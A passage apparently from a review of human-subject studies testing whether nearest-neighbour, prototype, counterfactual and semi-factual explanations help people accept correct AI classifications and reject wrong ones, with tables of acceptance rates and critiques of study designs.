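Marking which parts to compare can make examples more useful. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), people interviewed about a bird-identification app found whole-photograph examples intuitive but uninformative. They preferred explanations that drew boxes around parts of the bird and matched them to typical parts of the species. But one participant objected that feet, which the system had marked, distinguish very few species. A novice could not have made that objection and might have taken the feet as good evidence.

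People without expertise may also misjudge the system as a whole. Ford and Keane describe a study by Nourani, King and Ragan in which experts trusted a classifier more if its first answers were right. The order of its answers did not affect novices, but they overestimated its accuracy even after seeing it make many mistakes. They may have failed to recognize the mistakes, as most people did with Kannada. Ford and Keane also cite a study by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf in which explanations increased trust in a decision-support system among experts but not among non-experts, who perhaps knew too little to use the explanations.

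Teaching people about AI does not seem to fill this gap. Half of the participants in the first mushroom study read an introduction to how the app's AI worked, and it had no significant effect on their decisions. Teaching them about the subject may help more. Dikmen and Burns gave novice investors an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong, and told some of them why particular facts about a loan matter. Those investors made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and trusted it less. For Kannada, the equivalent would be to show people how much each digit can vary before it becomes a different digit, as Ford and Keane suggested after their first study. FGNS shows what a typical digit looks like, but not how much a digit can differ from that and still be acceptable.

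## Do examples help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones?

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes, and a person either accepts its answer or switches to the other class. Without an explanation, people accept 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 95% and 55% (these figures are invented). If the classifier is wrong 20% of the time, people without the explanation end up with the right class in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of cases.

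| Classifier's error rate | Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 85% |
| 40% | 78% | 75% |

The same explanation helps slightly with the better classifier and does harm with the worse one. If e is the error rate, the change in accuracy is

(1 − e) × (rise in acceptance of right answers) − e × (rise in acceptance of wrong answers)

With these figures, the gain and the loss cancel out at an error rate of 25%. Below that rate, the explanation makes people more accurate even though it makes them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with the gap between the two acceptance rates shrinking from 50 points to 40. The calculation assumes that people behave the same way at every error rate, which is doubtful, since seeing more errors changes how much they trust a system and how they use it.

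In user studies, people usually see a far higher proportion of errors than the model makes in ordinary use. An explanation that helps or harms in the laboratory may therefore have the opposite effect in practice.

### Neighbours from the predicted class only

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared nearest neighbours with heatmaps (also called saliency maps). They asked 320 people whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. About half judged ImageNet photographs, which mostly show familiar things, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the network's label and confidence score. Some also saw one of three kinds of heatmap, and others saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class.

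Before each question, every participant read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three photographs that the network had confidently and correctly placed in it. Even the group without explanations therefore had clear examples to compare with the query. The Kannada studies had no such group. This experiment tests whether close neighbours add anything to ordinary examples.

The table gives the results for unaltered photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. GradCAM and EP are heatmaps of what influenced the network's classification. The object map highlights whatever stands out in the photograph and does not depend on the network.

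| Shown with the label | ImageNet: right answers accepted | ImageNet: wrong answers rejected | Dogs: right answers accepted | Dogs: wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| GradCAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| EP | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Object map | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Three neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

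On ImageNet, people shown neighbours accepted slightly more right answers and rejected slightly more wrong ones than people shown only the confidence score. On dog images, they accepted 4 percentage points more of the right answers but also 9 points more of the wrong ones. Each group had only 30 to 35 people. In the full tests, which also included images altered to fool the network, people's accuracy on ImageNet was 76.1% with neighbours and 72.4% with the confidence score alone. On dogs, it was 57.2% with neighbours and 61.7% without, a statistically significant difference. On ImageNet, the paper reports that neighbours led to significantly higher accuracy than GradCAM and the object map, but not than the confidence score alone.

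The most likely reason for the difference is that people could judge similarity for themselves on ImageNet. When the network misclassified a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the neighbours were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so the mistake was easy to see. On the dog photographs, the neighbours often belonged to a breed that looked almost identical to the right one. Someone who can't tell a mountain dog from a Gordon setter will see three pictures of what looks like the same animal and accept the label.

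The dog experiment also gives a real example of an explanation whose value depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. The network misclassified half of the unaltered photographs, and on these photographs as a whole, showing people neighbours lowered their accuracy from 58.3% to 56.7%. Nguyen and colleagues then estimated accuracy if each kind of photograph appeared as often as it does in the original dataset. Neighbours then gave the highest accuracy, 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for the network alone with a threshold on its confidence score. The network gets about 71% of the dog photographs right with high confidence, and neighbours raised acceptance of these from 87% to 97%. People with neighbours still accepted two thirds of the wrong answers in the experiment, but wrong answers are much rarer in the original data.

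Eleven machine-learning researchers took the same ImageNet test. The six who saw neighbours judged 76.7% of the answers correctly, and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps judged 68.0% correctly. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result suggests that heatmaps' weakness isn't only due to lay people not knowing how to read them.

Developers often score a heatmap by checking whether it highlights the object a person has marked in the photograph. These scores barely predicted whether the heatmap helped people, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.22. A heatmap can cover the whole dog without showing which feature distinguishes its breed.

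### Is the picture format what matters?

*HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, suggests that examples are not simply a better format than heatmaps. Its 19 studies had 950 participants in total. In one task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the model's prediction, and said whether they believed the prediction was right. The researchers hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanation. The table shows the results for photographs of birds.

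| Method | What people saw | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | Heatmap | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Heatmap | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Parts of the bird matched to patches of training images | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | A short series of yes-or-no questions about such patches | 66.0% | 62.8% |

ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are classifiers designed to explain their predictions by comparing parts of an image with prototypes, which are patches of training images that the model treats as typical of a class. Their explanations are the closest to examples in this set. People using ProtoPNet were best at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a gap of 20 points, but the gap with ProtoTree was only 3 points. The two heatmap methods also differed widely, at 18 points and 5 points, so the particular method mattered more than whether it produced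 a heatmap or a patch.

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. *HIVE* calls this confirmation bias, a tendency to find support for an answer once someone has proposed it. However, no group judged the predictions without an explanation, because a photograph with no class name or explanation would give people nothing to judge. The figures therefore don't show how much the explanations contributed to people believing wrong predictions.

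*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticizes *HIVE* for hiding how strongly each prototype matched the image and for sorting the prototypes by class, although many of these models do not reason class by class. Some prototypes might therefore have helped more if people had seen them as the model uses them. The paper adds that *HIVE* asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, and these ratings tend to vary widely from person to person.

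*HIVE* has a second task that counters confirmation bias. People see four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and pick the right one. Because they have to compare the explanations, they can't just look for reasons to agree with one.

### Adding neighbours from rival classes

An explanation can also get people to compare classes when it shows only one prediction. *PCNN* (2023) does this with probable-class nearest neighbours, which are the training images closest to the query in each of the classifier's most likely classes. Suppose the classifier labels a bird as a Caspian tern. People who see only Caspian terns may agree because they don't know that other species look almost the same. If they also see the nearest image from each of four other species, they can check whether one of them is a better match.

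The researchers first used these neighbours to improve the classifier. A second network compared the query with the nearest image from each of the ten most likely species and estimated the probability that the two birds were the same species. The researchers multiplied this estimate by the classifier's probability for that species to re-rank the ten, which raised accuracy on 200 bird species from 85.8% to 88.6%.

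They then asked people whether the improved system had named each bird correctly. Each participant judged 30 photographs, drawn from a set in which half of the system's answers were wrong. One group of 33 saw neighbours from the predicted species only, and another group of 27 saw neighbours from the five most likely species.

| Neighbours shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
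|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted species only | 91.0% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| Five likeliest species | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.6% |

People who saw neighbours from a single species rejected fewer than a quarter of the wrong answers. Those who saw rival species rejected twice as many, but they also rejected more of the right answers. They accepted right answers at a rate 29 percentage points higher than wrong ones, compared with 13 in the other group, so they were better at telling the two apart as well as more sceptical.

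Despite that improvement, people would be less accurate overall in ordinary use, because the system is wrong on only 11.4% of the birds. If they kept the same acceptance rates, they would judge about 83% of its answers correctly with neighbours from the predicted species and 76% with neighbours from all five. Someone who accepted every answer would be right 88.6% of the time. Neighbours from all five species would help only if the system were wrong on more than about 29% of the birds.

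Accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one, though one may be worse than the other. In 100 ordinary cases, showing the rivals would lead people to catch about three more errors and reject about ten more right answers. That would not be worthwhile for a birdwatcher, but it could be for a doctor if missing an error is more than three times as bad as taking an unnecessary second look.

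The experiment also had no group without examples, so it cannot show whether neighbours from the predicted species made people worse at rejecting errors or just failed to help. The comparison still fits the mushroom and bird studies, in which people were better at rejecting wrong answers when the examples gave them a reason for doubt. FGNS is meant to give that reason by showing typical members of the predicted class. Rival neighbours do so more directly, because they can show people what the right answer would look like.

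### Showing whether the model was right before

The examples in most of these studies come with a class name, and people have to trust that the past case supports the present answer. A system can also show its prediction for each past case alongside the true answer. If it got two very similar cases wrong, people have good reason to doubt its present answer.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 26 people. Half judged whether a person in US census data earned more than $50,000. The others read short online biographies and chose the person's profession from five options. Each participant made 16 decisions alone, then made them again with a model's help while thinking aloud. For eight of these, they saw how much each feature had contributed to the model's prediction. For the other eight, they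 saw the two nearest training cases, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

The model was right in 10 of the 16 cases. The table pools the two tasks, using the published counts of decisions.

| | Decisions correct when the model was right | Decisions correct when the model was wrong | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70% | 44% | 61% |
| Model with feature weights | 88% | 21% | 63% |
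| Model with two examples | 88% | 44% | 71% |

When the model was right, people improved by the same amount with either explanation. When it was wrong, people shown feature weights often followed it and made many mistakes they had avoided alone, while people shown examples did as well as they had alone. People shown examples were also more accurate than the model, which was right 62.5% of the time. Researchers call this complementary performance, and many studies of people working with AI have failed to find it.

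Much of the difference seems to come from cases where the model had been wrong about both neighbours. This happened in 23 of the 78 decisions where the model was wrong and in none of the 130 where it was right, so it was a reliable sign of an error. People reached the right answer in 20 of those 23 decisions. In most of the model's errors (the other 55), the model had been right about at least one neighbour, and people reached the right answer only 14 times.

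The examples also taught some participants about the task. One disagreed with the model's classification of a person as a teacher because the biography mentioned the same kind of sophisticated art venues as those of the two neighbours, who were both professors. When the participant and the model both started with the wrong answer, participants with examples reached the right one in 10 of 40 decisions, compared with 3 of 47 for those with feature weights. They could not have done this by always copying the neighbours' true answers, which would have been only 63% accurate on incomes and 60% on professions.

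Chen and colleagues also found that feature weights interfered with people's own judgement. In the biographies, the weights appeared as coloured highlights on the text, and one participant complained that these made them "think less". The examples appeared beside the case, so people could form an opinion before looking at them. Part of the examples' advantage may therefore come from the layout, which a designer could change.

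The study is small, and most of its participants had considerable experience with machine learning. The improvement in accuracy with examples was statistically significant for professions but only marginally so for incomes. No participant saw the model's prediction without an explanation, and the prediction alone might have produced the same improvement when the model was right. The comparison between the two explanations is therefore stronger evidence than the comparison with participants working alone.

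The same warning would be harder to give with a deep network. Many networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so there are few past mistakes to show. The past cases would need to come from data kept out of training. The Dublin group left misclassified training cases out of its tests of twin systems, but those are the kind of case that warned people in this study.

### True answers that always support the advice

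van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, also told people what had turned out to be right in past cases, with a much less encouraging result. Their participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and decided whether to take more or less insulin than usual, with advice from a program. One group saw the advice alone. Another saw a rule, such as that the program would have given different advice if the temperature had been above 30 degrees. The third saw two examples. For instance, if it was 8 degrees and the program advised a lower dose, the examples might say that the same advice had proved correct yesterday at 7 degrees, and that a normal dose had proved correct two months ago at 31 degrees.

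In the main test of reliance, 45 people practised on 18 cases, learning the right answer each time, and then made 30 more decisions. A program advised them throughout, and its advice was right two thirds of the time in both rounds. People shown examples followed the advice significantly more often than people given no explanation. So did people shown rules, though the evidence for rules was weaker. Neither explanation led to significantly more correct decisions.

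The researchers conclude that both explanations persuaded people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. They counted how often people followed the advice overall, without separating right advice from wrong. They inferred their conclusion from an increase in following advice without a detectable increase in correct decisions. If people had followed only the right advice more often, they would have made more correct decisions. However, with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

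These examples included a case with different advice and showed true outcomes, the two features that helped people in the other studies. But the program always chose a similar case in which its advice had been right and a contrasting case in which the alternative had been right, so its current advice looked well founded whether or not it was. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the search picked the two nearest cases regardless of whether the model had been right about them, so the examples could reveal its mistakes.

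The program's errors were also hard to detect from a pair of examples because they came from slightly wrong thresholds. For instance, the program treated heat as a reason for a higher dose only above 31 degrees, when the correct threshold was 26. Cases at 7 and 31 degrees don't show that a decision at 28 degrees is wrong, so participants had to learn this from the feedback during practice.

Chen and colleagues cite another result that differs from theirs, Wang and Yin's finding that feature weights did more than examples to help people rely on a model appropriately. Other studies found that examples were better at revealing errors, usually because people noticed that the examples did not resemble the case. Those studies used different kinds of examples and data, so they do not support a single ranking of examples against feature weights.

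### Marking the parts that match

People who struggle to judge whether two images are alike may do better if the explanation marks what to compare. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) built two classifiers that match parts of the query to parts of training images and base their predictions on the matches. In tests with ImageNet and bird photographs, people found explanations showing these matches more useful than plain nearest neighbours. The explanations also helped people reject wrong answers more accurately than any other method tested, and people working with the classifiers outperformed both people alone and the classifiers alone.

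The classifiers were 1 to 2 points less accurate than standard ones on ordinary test images, but 1 to 4 points more accurate on unusual ones. Someone choosing between them would have to weigh the small loss in accuracy on ordinary images against the improvement in people's decisions.

In this case the marked parts helped determine the prediction. In their 2023 experiment, Kenny and colleagues instead drew boxes around matching features to explain an existing network's answers, and the result was far weaker. People rated how correct the network's answer was on a scale from 1 to 5. The boxes reliably changed the ratings only for some ambiguous photographs, where people rejected the wrong label less firmly than they did for other photographs. In one of two sets of photographs, the average rating for these ambiguous ones was 3.04 with the box and 2.83 without it.

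One of the ambiguous photographs showed a pot pie decorated with lemons. The network had labelled it "lemon", and the box pointed to a lemon. People who saw the box could reasonably decide that the network's answer was partly right, and the researchers describe the higher rating as appropriate calibration. By the dataset's labels, though, the boxes made people more inclined to accept an error. Showing people which part of an image the network relied on can make an answer seem more reasonable without helping them decide whether to use it.

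The evidence for even this small effect is weak. The researchers separated the ambiguous photographs from the others after seeing the ratings, and the set that showed the effect contained only four photographs. They also used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. The p-value was 0.036, which would have missed the usual threshold in a two-tailed test. Participants rated correctness but were not asked to accept or reject an answer, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about reliance.

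### Predicting the system, liking it and relying on it

Many studies of examples measure something easier than reliance, often performance on a proxy task in which people predict the system's answers instead of using them to make a decision. Success on a proxy task may not carry over to decisions. In the baseball study by Glasgow and colleagues, neighbours helped people predict the classifier's answers but made them worse at labelling the photographs themselves. People who can predict the classifier's answer still need to know the right answer to catch an error.

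People who saw neighbours in that study made better predictions but were slightly less confident in them (4.75 out of 7, compared with 4.89). Ranking the two displays by users' confidence would therefore have favoured the one that led to worse predictions.

Van der Waa and colleagues tested understanding in a separate experiment with 45 other people. Those who had seen rules were better at naming the factor behind the program's advice and felt that they understood it better, but they were not significantly better at predicting its advice in new cases. Their feeling of understanding was also unrelated to how well they did. Examples produced no significant improvement on any of these measures, although the same kind of example had persuaded people to follow the program's advice in the other experiment.

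*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) tested two kinds of examples on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a network tries to recognize what people are drawing. Normative examples show what drawings of a class usually look like, and comparative examples show similar drawings for people to compare with their own. When the network failed to recognize a drawing, people who saw normative examples felt that they understood the network better and thought it more capable.

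Comparative examples did not always improve opinions of the network, possibly because they sometimes exposed its limitations. Seeing those limitations is useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a system. A developer who wanted the display that made the network seem more capable would choose the normative examples, even though the network had just failed. The QuickDraw study cannot show which display would lead to better decisions, because participants were playing a game and did not have to decide whether to use the network's answer.

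*Example and Feature importance-based Explanations for Black-box Machine Learning Models* (Adhikari, 2018), a master's thesis from Delft, measured both opinions and acceptance. Examples did better than feature importance or no explanation on transparency, on whether people felt they had enough information, and on their confidence, but the kind of explanation made no significant difference to acceptance. As with the Dublin group's trust questionnaires, a change on one measure did not come with a change on another.

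### Doctors and other users of AI advice

Doctors are important to test because they know the subject and often have to decide whether a prediction is safe to use. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) watched 14 physicians use a network that classified single heartbeats as normal or as one of three kinds of irregular rhythm. The network classified 98.3% of its test cases correctly. One display showed the nearest heartbeats from any class, how similar they were to the new one, and how many belonged to each class. Another showed which parts of the signal had been important to the prediction.

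With the second display, physicians often convinced themselves that wrong predictions were right, abandoning their first assessment and searching the signal for something that would justify the network's answer. With neighbours, they could see when the network was uncertain between two classes and relate this to medical differences between the heartbeats. They could also judge whether the neighbours varied because heartbeats of that kind are ambiguous or because the network had learned the wrong features.

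This fits the finding that rival classes encourage people to question an answer, and these users knew enough to make the comparison. The physicians could also edit the heartbeat and see how the network's output changed, so the neighbours were not the new interface's only advantage. The study was designed to observe how the physicians reasoned, and 14 people are too few to estimate precisely how many more errors doctors would reject.

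Recent work on other kinds of explanation gives little reason to expect that explanations automatically help people tell right advice from wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarizes clinical research in which almost every type of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice, without necessarily improving their ability to judge it. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Decisions improved overall, but the paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

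Citations are closer to examples because both offer outside evidence that a person can check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied physicians using an assistant called CORA. When a physician's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, the physician switched in 64.3% of cases. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 35.4% of cases. This rose to 65% (15 of 23 cases) when physicians judged that a citation supported CORA's wrong answer. The bird experts in the earlier study made the same kind of mistake when all three photographs matched the AI's wrong answer.

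## Do people understand semi-factual and counterfactual explanations?

A nearest neighbour is a real case that people can compare with the case being explained. To use a counterfactual or semi-factual, they have to imagine a case that never happened and work out what follows from it. Psychologists studied this kind of thinking long before anyone used it to explain a classifier, and found that it can change what people believe about causes. Far fewer studies have tested whether it helps people understand an AI system.

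### How "even if" weakens a cause

*Semifactual "even if" thinking* (McCloy and Byrne, 2002) reported the first systematic comparison of "even if" and "if only" thinking. In the study, 367 students in Dublin imagined being a runner who sprains an ankle the day before an Olympic race. The runner chooses a well-known painkiller over a newer one, suffers nausea and drowsiness, and misses a bronze medal by a tenth of a second.

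Some students then read that athletes who took the newer drug had the same side effects, others read that those athletes had none, and the rest read nothing about those athletes. Within each group, some students also completed a thought beginning "even if", and others one beginning "if only". Everyone then rated, from 1 to 9, how far the choice of painkiller had caused the failure, how much they regretted the choice and how bad they felt.

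| | Choice as a cause | Regret | Feeling bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read that the newer drug had the same side effects | 4.26 | 4.08 | 7.07 |
| Read that the newer drug had no side effects | 6.23 | 6.78 | 7.06 |
| Read nothing about the newer drug | 5.25 | 5.73 | 7.16 |
| Completed an "even if" thought | 4.82 | 5.29 | 6.68 |
| Completed an "if only" thought | 5.23 | 5.36 | 7.29 |
| Completed no thought | 5.67 | 5.88 | 7.30 |

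Students who learned that the newer drug would have been just as bad saw their choice as less of a cause and regretted it less. McCloy and Byrne's explanation is that people keep two possibilities in mind, one in which the runner takes the old drug and feels ill, and one in which the runner takes the new drug and feels ill. The illness happens either way, so it no longer seems to depend on the choice.

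Completing a thought had weaker effects. "Even if" thoughts lowered the causal ratings and made students feel less bad, but the drop in regret could have been due to chance. "If only" thoughts did not raise any of the ratings, perhaps because students were free to think about the accident or something else instead of the drug.

An AI system's explanation is more like the information about the other athletes, because the system supplies both the alternative and its outcome. That information affected judgments of cause and regret more than self-generated thoughts did, so semi-factual explanations might affect people's beliefs more than the results for those thoughts suggest.

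### Informed or resigned?

The lower causal rating was correct in the runner's case because the other drug would not have helped. A semi-factual about a classifier can likewise show people which changes are not worth making.

Aryal and Keane claim that semi-factuals dissuade people from questioning outcomes, citing a 2008 study of persuasion by David Green, and warn that such explanations are open to misuse. In the standard example, a bank tells a refused applicant that doubling their savings would not have helped. Kenny and Huang object that this makes the applicant's situation look hopeless.

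The danger is greatest when the decision is wrong. A program that generates semi-factuals checks only whether the model's answer stays the same, not whether that answer is right. Suppose a bank's model refuses a good applicant because of an error in their credit record. The program can correctly list several changes that would not have altered the refusal. An applicant who reads the list may conclude that the refusal was inevitable instead of asking the bank to check its records.

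This worry goes beyond what the runner experiment measured. Students rated a choice of their own, after reading as a fact in the story that the other drug had the same effects. They were not asked whether they would challenge someone else's decision. People might trust an "even if" statement less when it comes from a bank than when it is part of a story, or they might suspect that the bank is making excuses.

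Kenny and Huang avoid the problem by giving semi-factuals only to people who got the outcome they wanted. They argue that this removes any danger of manipulating people into accepting a bad outcome. However, a favourable decision can also be a mistake, as when a bank approves a loan the borrower can't repay.

### Which explanation do people find useful?

Kenny and Huang tested their idea on 15 people in the United States, who each read about six loan applications. The bank had accepted three and refused three. For each application, participants saw a semi-factual and a counterfactual and rated how useful both were from 1 to 5.

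| Outcome | Semi-factual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Loan accepted | 3.60 | 2.33 |
| Loan refused | 2.60 | 4.53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. They make sense if people value information they can act on. Refused applicants can learn from a counterfactual how to get the loan. For accepted applicants, a counterfactual shows what would have lost them the loan, while a semi-factual may show how they could get better terms. The ratings may therefore depend less on the form of the explanation than on whether it points to something the person wants.

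The semi-factuals came from S-GEN, which looks for changes that benefit the person, and the counterfactuals came from DiCE, which does not. Semi-factuals picked without regard to benefit might have scored lower. Kenny and Huang also did not define "useful", and they acknowledge that they measured perceived usefulness rather than practical gain.

*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* reports two more preference studies, again with 15 people each. Participants read 32 loan scenarios, half accepted and half refused, and chose which of two semi-factuals would be more useful feedback for the customer.

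In the first study, one version of the explanation gave only the change ("Even if you asked for $65,000 you would be successful") and the other added the hidden feature ("as you have a fair credit score"). People chose the longer version 69% of the time for accepted loans and 80% of the time for refused ones. In the second study, neither version named a hidden feature, but the Informative Semi-Factual method (ISF) had scored one version as good and the other as bad. People chose the good version 69% of the time for accepted loans and 81% of the time for refused ones.

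The evidence is weaker than 240 choices would normally provide, because choices by the same person are not independent. Someone who likes reasons will keep choosing the version that gives one. Fifteen people judging 16 scenarios make 240 choices for each outcome, and the significance reported for the first study (p < 0.0001) is possible only if the test counted all 240 separately. At the other extreme, if each person made the same choice in every scenario, 69% would mean about ten or eleven people out of 15, which could easily happen by chance. A result of 80% would mean 12 people, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. The true strength of the evidence lies between these extremes and depends on how much individuals varied.

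There are also simpler explanations for both preferences. The longer version in the first study contained a reason, and people may like being given any reason. Adding an irrelevant feature to some explanations would have tested this. In the second study, the good semi-factuals changed the key feature by more than the bad ones did. Aryal and Keane suggest that people may sense that another factor is involved even when the explanation doesn't mention it, but participants may simply have preferred larger numbers.

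Participants had to choose between two semi-factuals, with no counterfactual option, so the high percentages for refused loans do not show that semi-factuals suit refusals. Kenny and Huang's participants, who saw both kinds of explanation, strongly preferred the counterfactual.

None of these studies measured understanding. A participant could have chosen the ISF explanation every time without being able to predict whether the bank would approve the next applicant.

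### Can people predict what the system will do?

*Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) asked people to make predictions. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to choose actions that earn rewards. The agent in this study moved around a grid of 25 squares and had to shoot a dragon. It could shoot only along a row or column clear of trees and walls, and it could chop obstacles down.

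The researchers compared S-GEN with two methods of their own. SGRL-Advance looks for situations that the agent could reach within the next three actions and in which it would still make the same choice. SGRL-Rewind goes back up to three actions and works out where the agent would be now if it had acted differently. For example, either method might show that the agent would still not shoot if a particular tree were gone.

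Ninety people in three groups studied nine examples with explanations, then predicted an agent's next action in new situations without explanations. They were right 68.6% of the time after seeing S-GEN's explanations, 75.0% after SGRL-Rewind's and 77.6% after SGRL-Advance's, but the differences were not statistically significant. No group studied the examples without explanations, so people might have predicted the agent's actions equally well from the examples alone.

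Gajcin and colleagues call participants' ratings of the explanations encouraging because the scores were all above 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the midpoint of that scale is 3, so a score just above 2.5 would be slightly unfavourable.

Counterfactuals have had better tests. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) used a simulated app that assessed whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. People saw the app's decisions with counterfactual explanations, causal explanations ("because…") or plain descriptions, and then predicted its decisions in new cases.

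People who had seen counterfactuals predicted the app's decisions more accurately than those who had seen only descriptions, but no more accurately than those who had seen causal explanations. They were much more satisfied with the explanations than the causal group (27.8 against 22.8 on the satisfaction scale) and trusted them more (26.2 against 20.2). The causal group tended to be less satisfied than people who got no explanation. A developer who compared the two kinds by satisfaction alone could wrongly conclude that people learn much more from counterfactuals.

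Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, summarize this experiment more favourably, saying counterfactuals led to better understanding than causal explanations as well. They call the overall evidence on counterfactuals mixed. For example, when other researchers asked people to work out what a model would do if an input were different, people took longer, found the task harder and made more mistakes than on other questions, which suggests that understanding a counterfactual takes extra effort.

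Explanations can also improve understanding more than satisfaction. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals made people better at predicting a model's decisions but did not reliably raise their confidence or trust in it.

Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne (2023) added a comparison between a familiar subject, drinking and driving, and an unfamiliar one, chemical safety. People judged counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations, but again did not predict the AI's decisions better with them. Counterfactuals did improve accuracy more than causal explanations when people made their own decisions. This is a reason to measure other kinds of understanding separately from prediction.

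People predicted the AI's decisions better in the familiar domain than in the unfamiliar one when the AI was right, but worse when it was wrong, probably because their own knowledge pointed to the correct answer. Knowing the subject can therefore make errors harder to predict, even though the comparison of MNIST and Kannada digits suggests that it helps people recognize them.

In the Alien Zoo experiments, Ulrike Kuhl, André Artelt and Barbara Hammer used a task in which people could rely on almost no prior knowledge. Players of an online game chose which plants to feed a group of aliens and tried to make the group grow. Some players received counterfactuals showing which choice of plants would have worked better, and they learned to feed the aliens better than players who received none.

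The group then compared two kinds of counterfactual. One made the smallest change that gave a better result, and the other also had to resemble the model's training data, which is a computed measure of plausibility. Players in this game learned more from the smallest changes, although both sets of players reported similar experiences in a questionnaire. The counterfactuals also told players what to do next, so players may have done well by following good instructions, without necessarily understanding the model.

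### What people read into a counterfactual

People can also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. Suppose a program predicts that someone has a high risk of heart disease, mostly because of their cholesterol. The smallest change that would lower the predicted risk might be slightly lower blood pressure and a little more exercise. A counterfactual would mention only blood pressure and exercise, and the person might conclude that those two features matter most.

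In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), Xuan, Small and colleagues tested for this mistake. They showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for a program that predicted the risk of chronic diseases. One kind was a counterfactual, for example that the program would have rated a high-risk person low-risk if they had a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 30. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement true or false, but not the other.

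Participants could judge one of the two statements about the counterfactual from the information it gave, but only 53% did so correctly. By comparison, 85% were correct for a chart showing how the prediction changed with two features, and 68% for a bar chart of each feature's overall importance. The other statement about the counterfactual was about how important the listed features were, and 39% recognized that they could not tell.

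That 39% was the best result for any of the four explanations. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easy to understand are also easy to over-interpret. The pattern may also arise because people who do not understand an explanation at all answer "cannot infer" to everything, which is correct for the statement the explanation leaves open. People who gave that correct answer were less confident than those who got it wrong, which could reflect either confusion or proper caution. If confusion produced many of the correct answers, even fewer than 39% understood the limits of a counterfactual.

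This study used decision trees and logistic regressions, which were simple enough for the researchers to confirm that every explanation was accurate. The misunderstandings therefore came from how people interpreted accurate explanations.

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose adding a second explanation that corrects the likely misreading of the first. Alongside the counterfactual about blood pressure and exercise, the person would see how much each feature contributed to the prediction, with cholesterol contributing most. The contributions would show that blood pressure and exercise are not the most important features, and the counterfactual would show that lowering cholesterol is not the only way to change the prediction.

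Their framework describes what an explanation Y adds to an explanation X as

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount that X and Y share. In invented units, suppose a set of decision rules contains 10 units of information but shares 8 with the counterfactual. It adds only 2. A list of feature contributions that also contains 10 units but shares 3 adds 7.

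The largest gain is not always best. A chart of each feature's importance across all patients might have almost no overlap with the counterfactual, but people could struggle to connect it with one patient's prediction. Xuan and colleagues therefore look for a small overlap, though they do not give an exact way to measure these quantities for a real pair of explanations.

They have not yet tested the idea on users. A second explanation takes more effort to read and may itself be misread. In the 2025 experiment, people were less likely to recognize the limits of the feature-importance bar chart than those of the counterfactual. In Chen and colleagues' study, feature weights also led people to follow a wrong model, so a second explanation that corrects one misunderstanding could increase over-reliance.

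The same framework applies to nearest neighbours. Xuan and colleagues note that neighbours show the training cases closest to an input, but not how the model behaves overall. For example, seeing three training images of zeros that match an input doesn't tell a user how often the classifier misclassifies a 6.

### How people correct a misread digit

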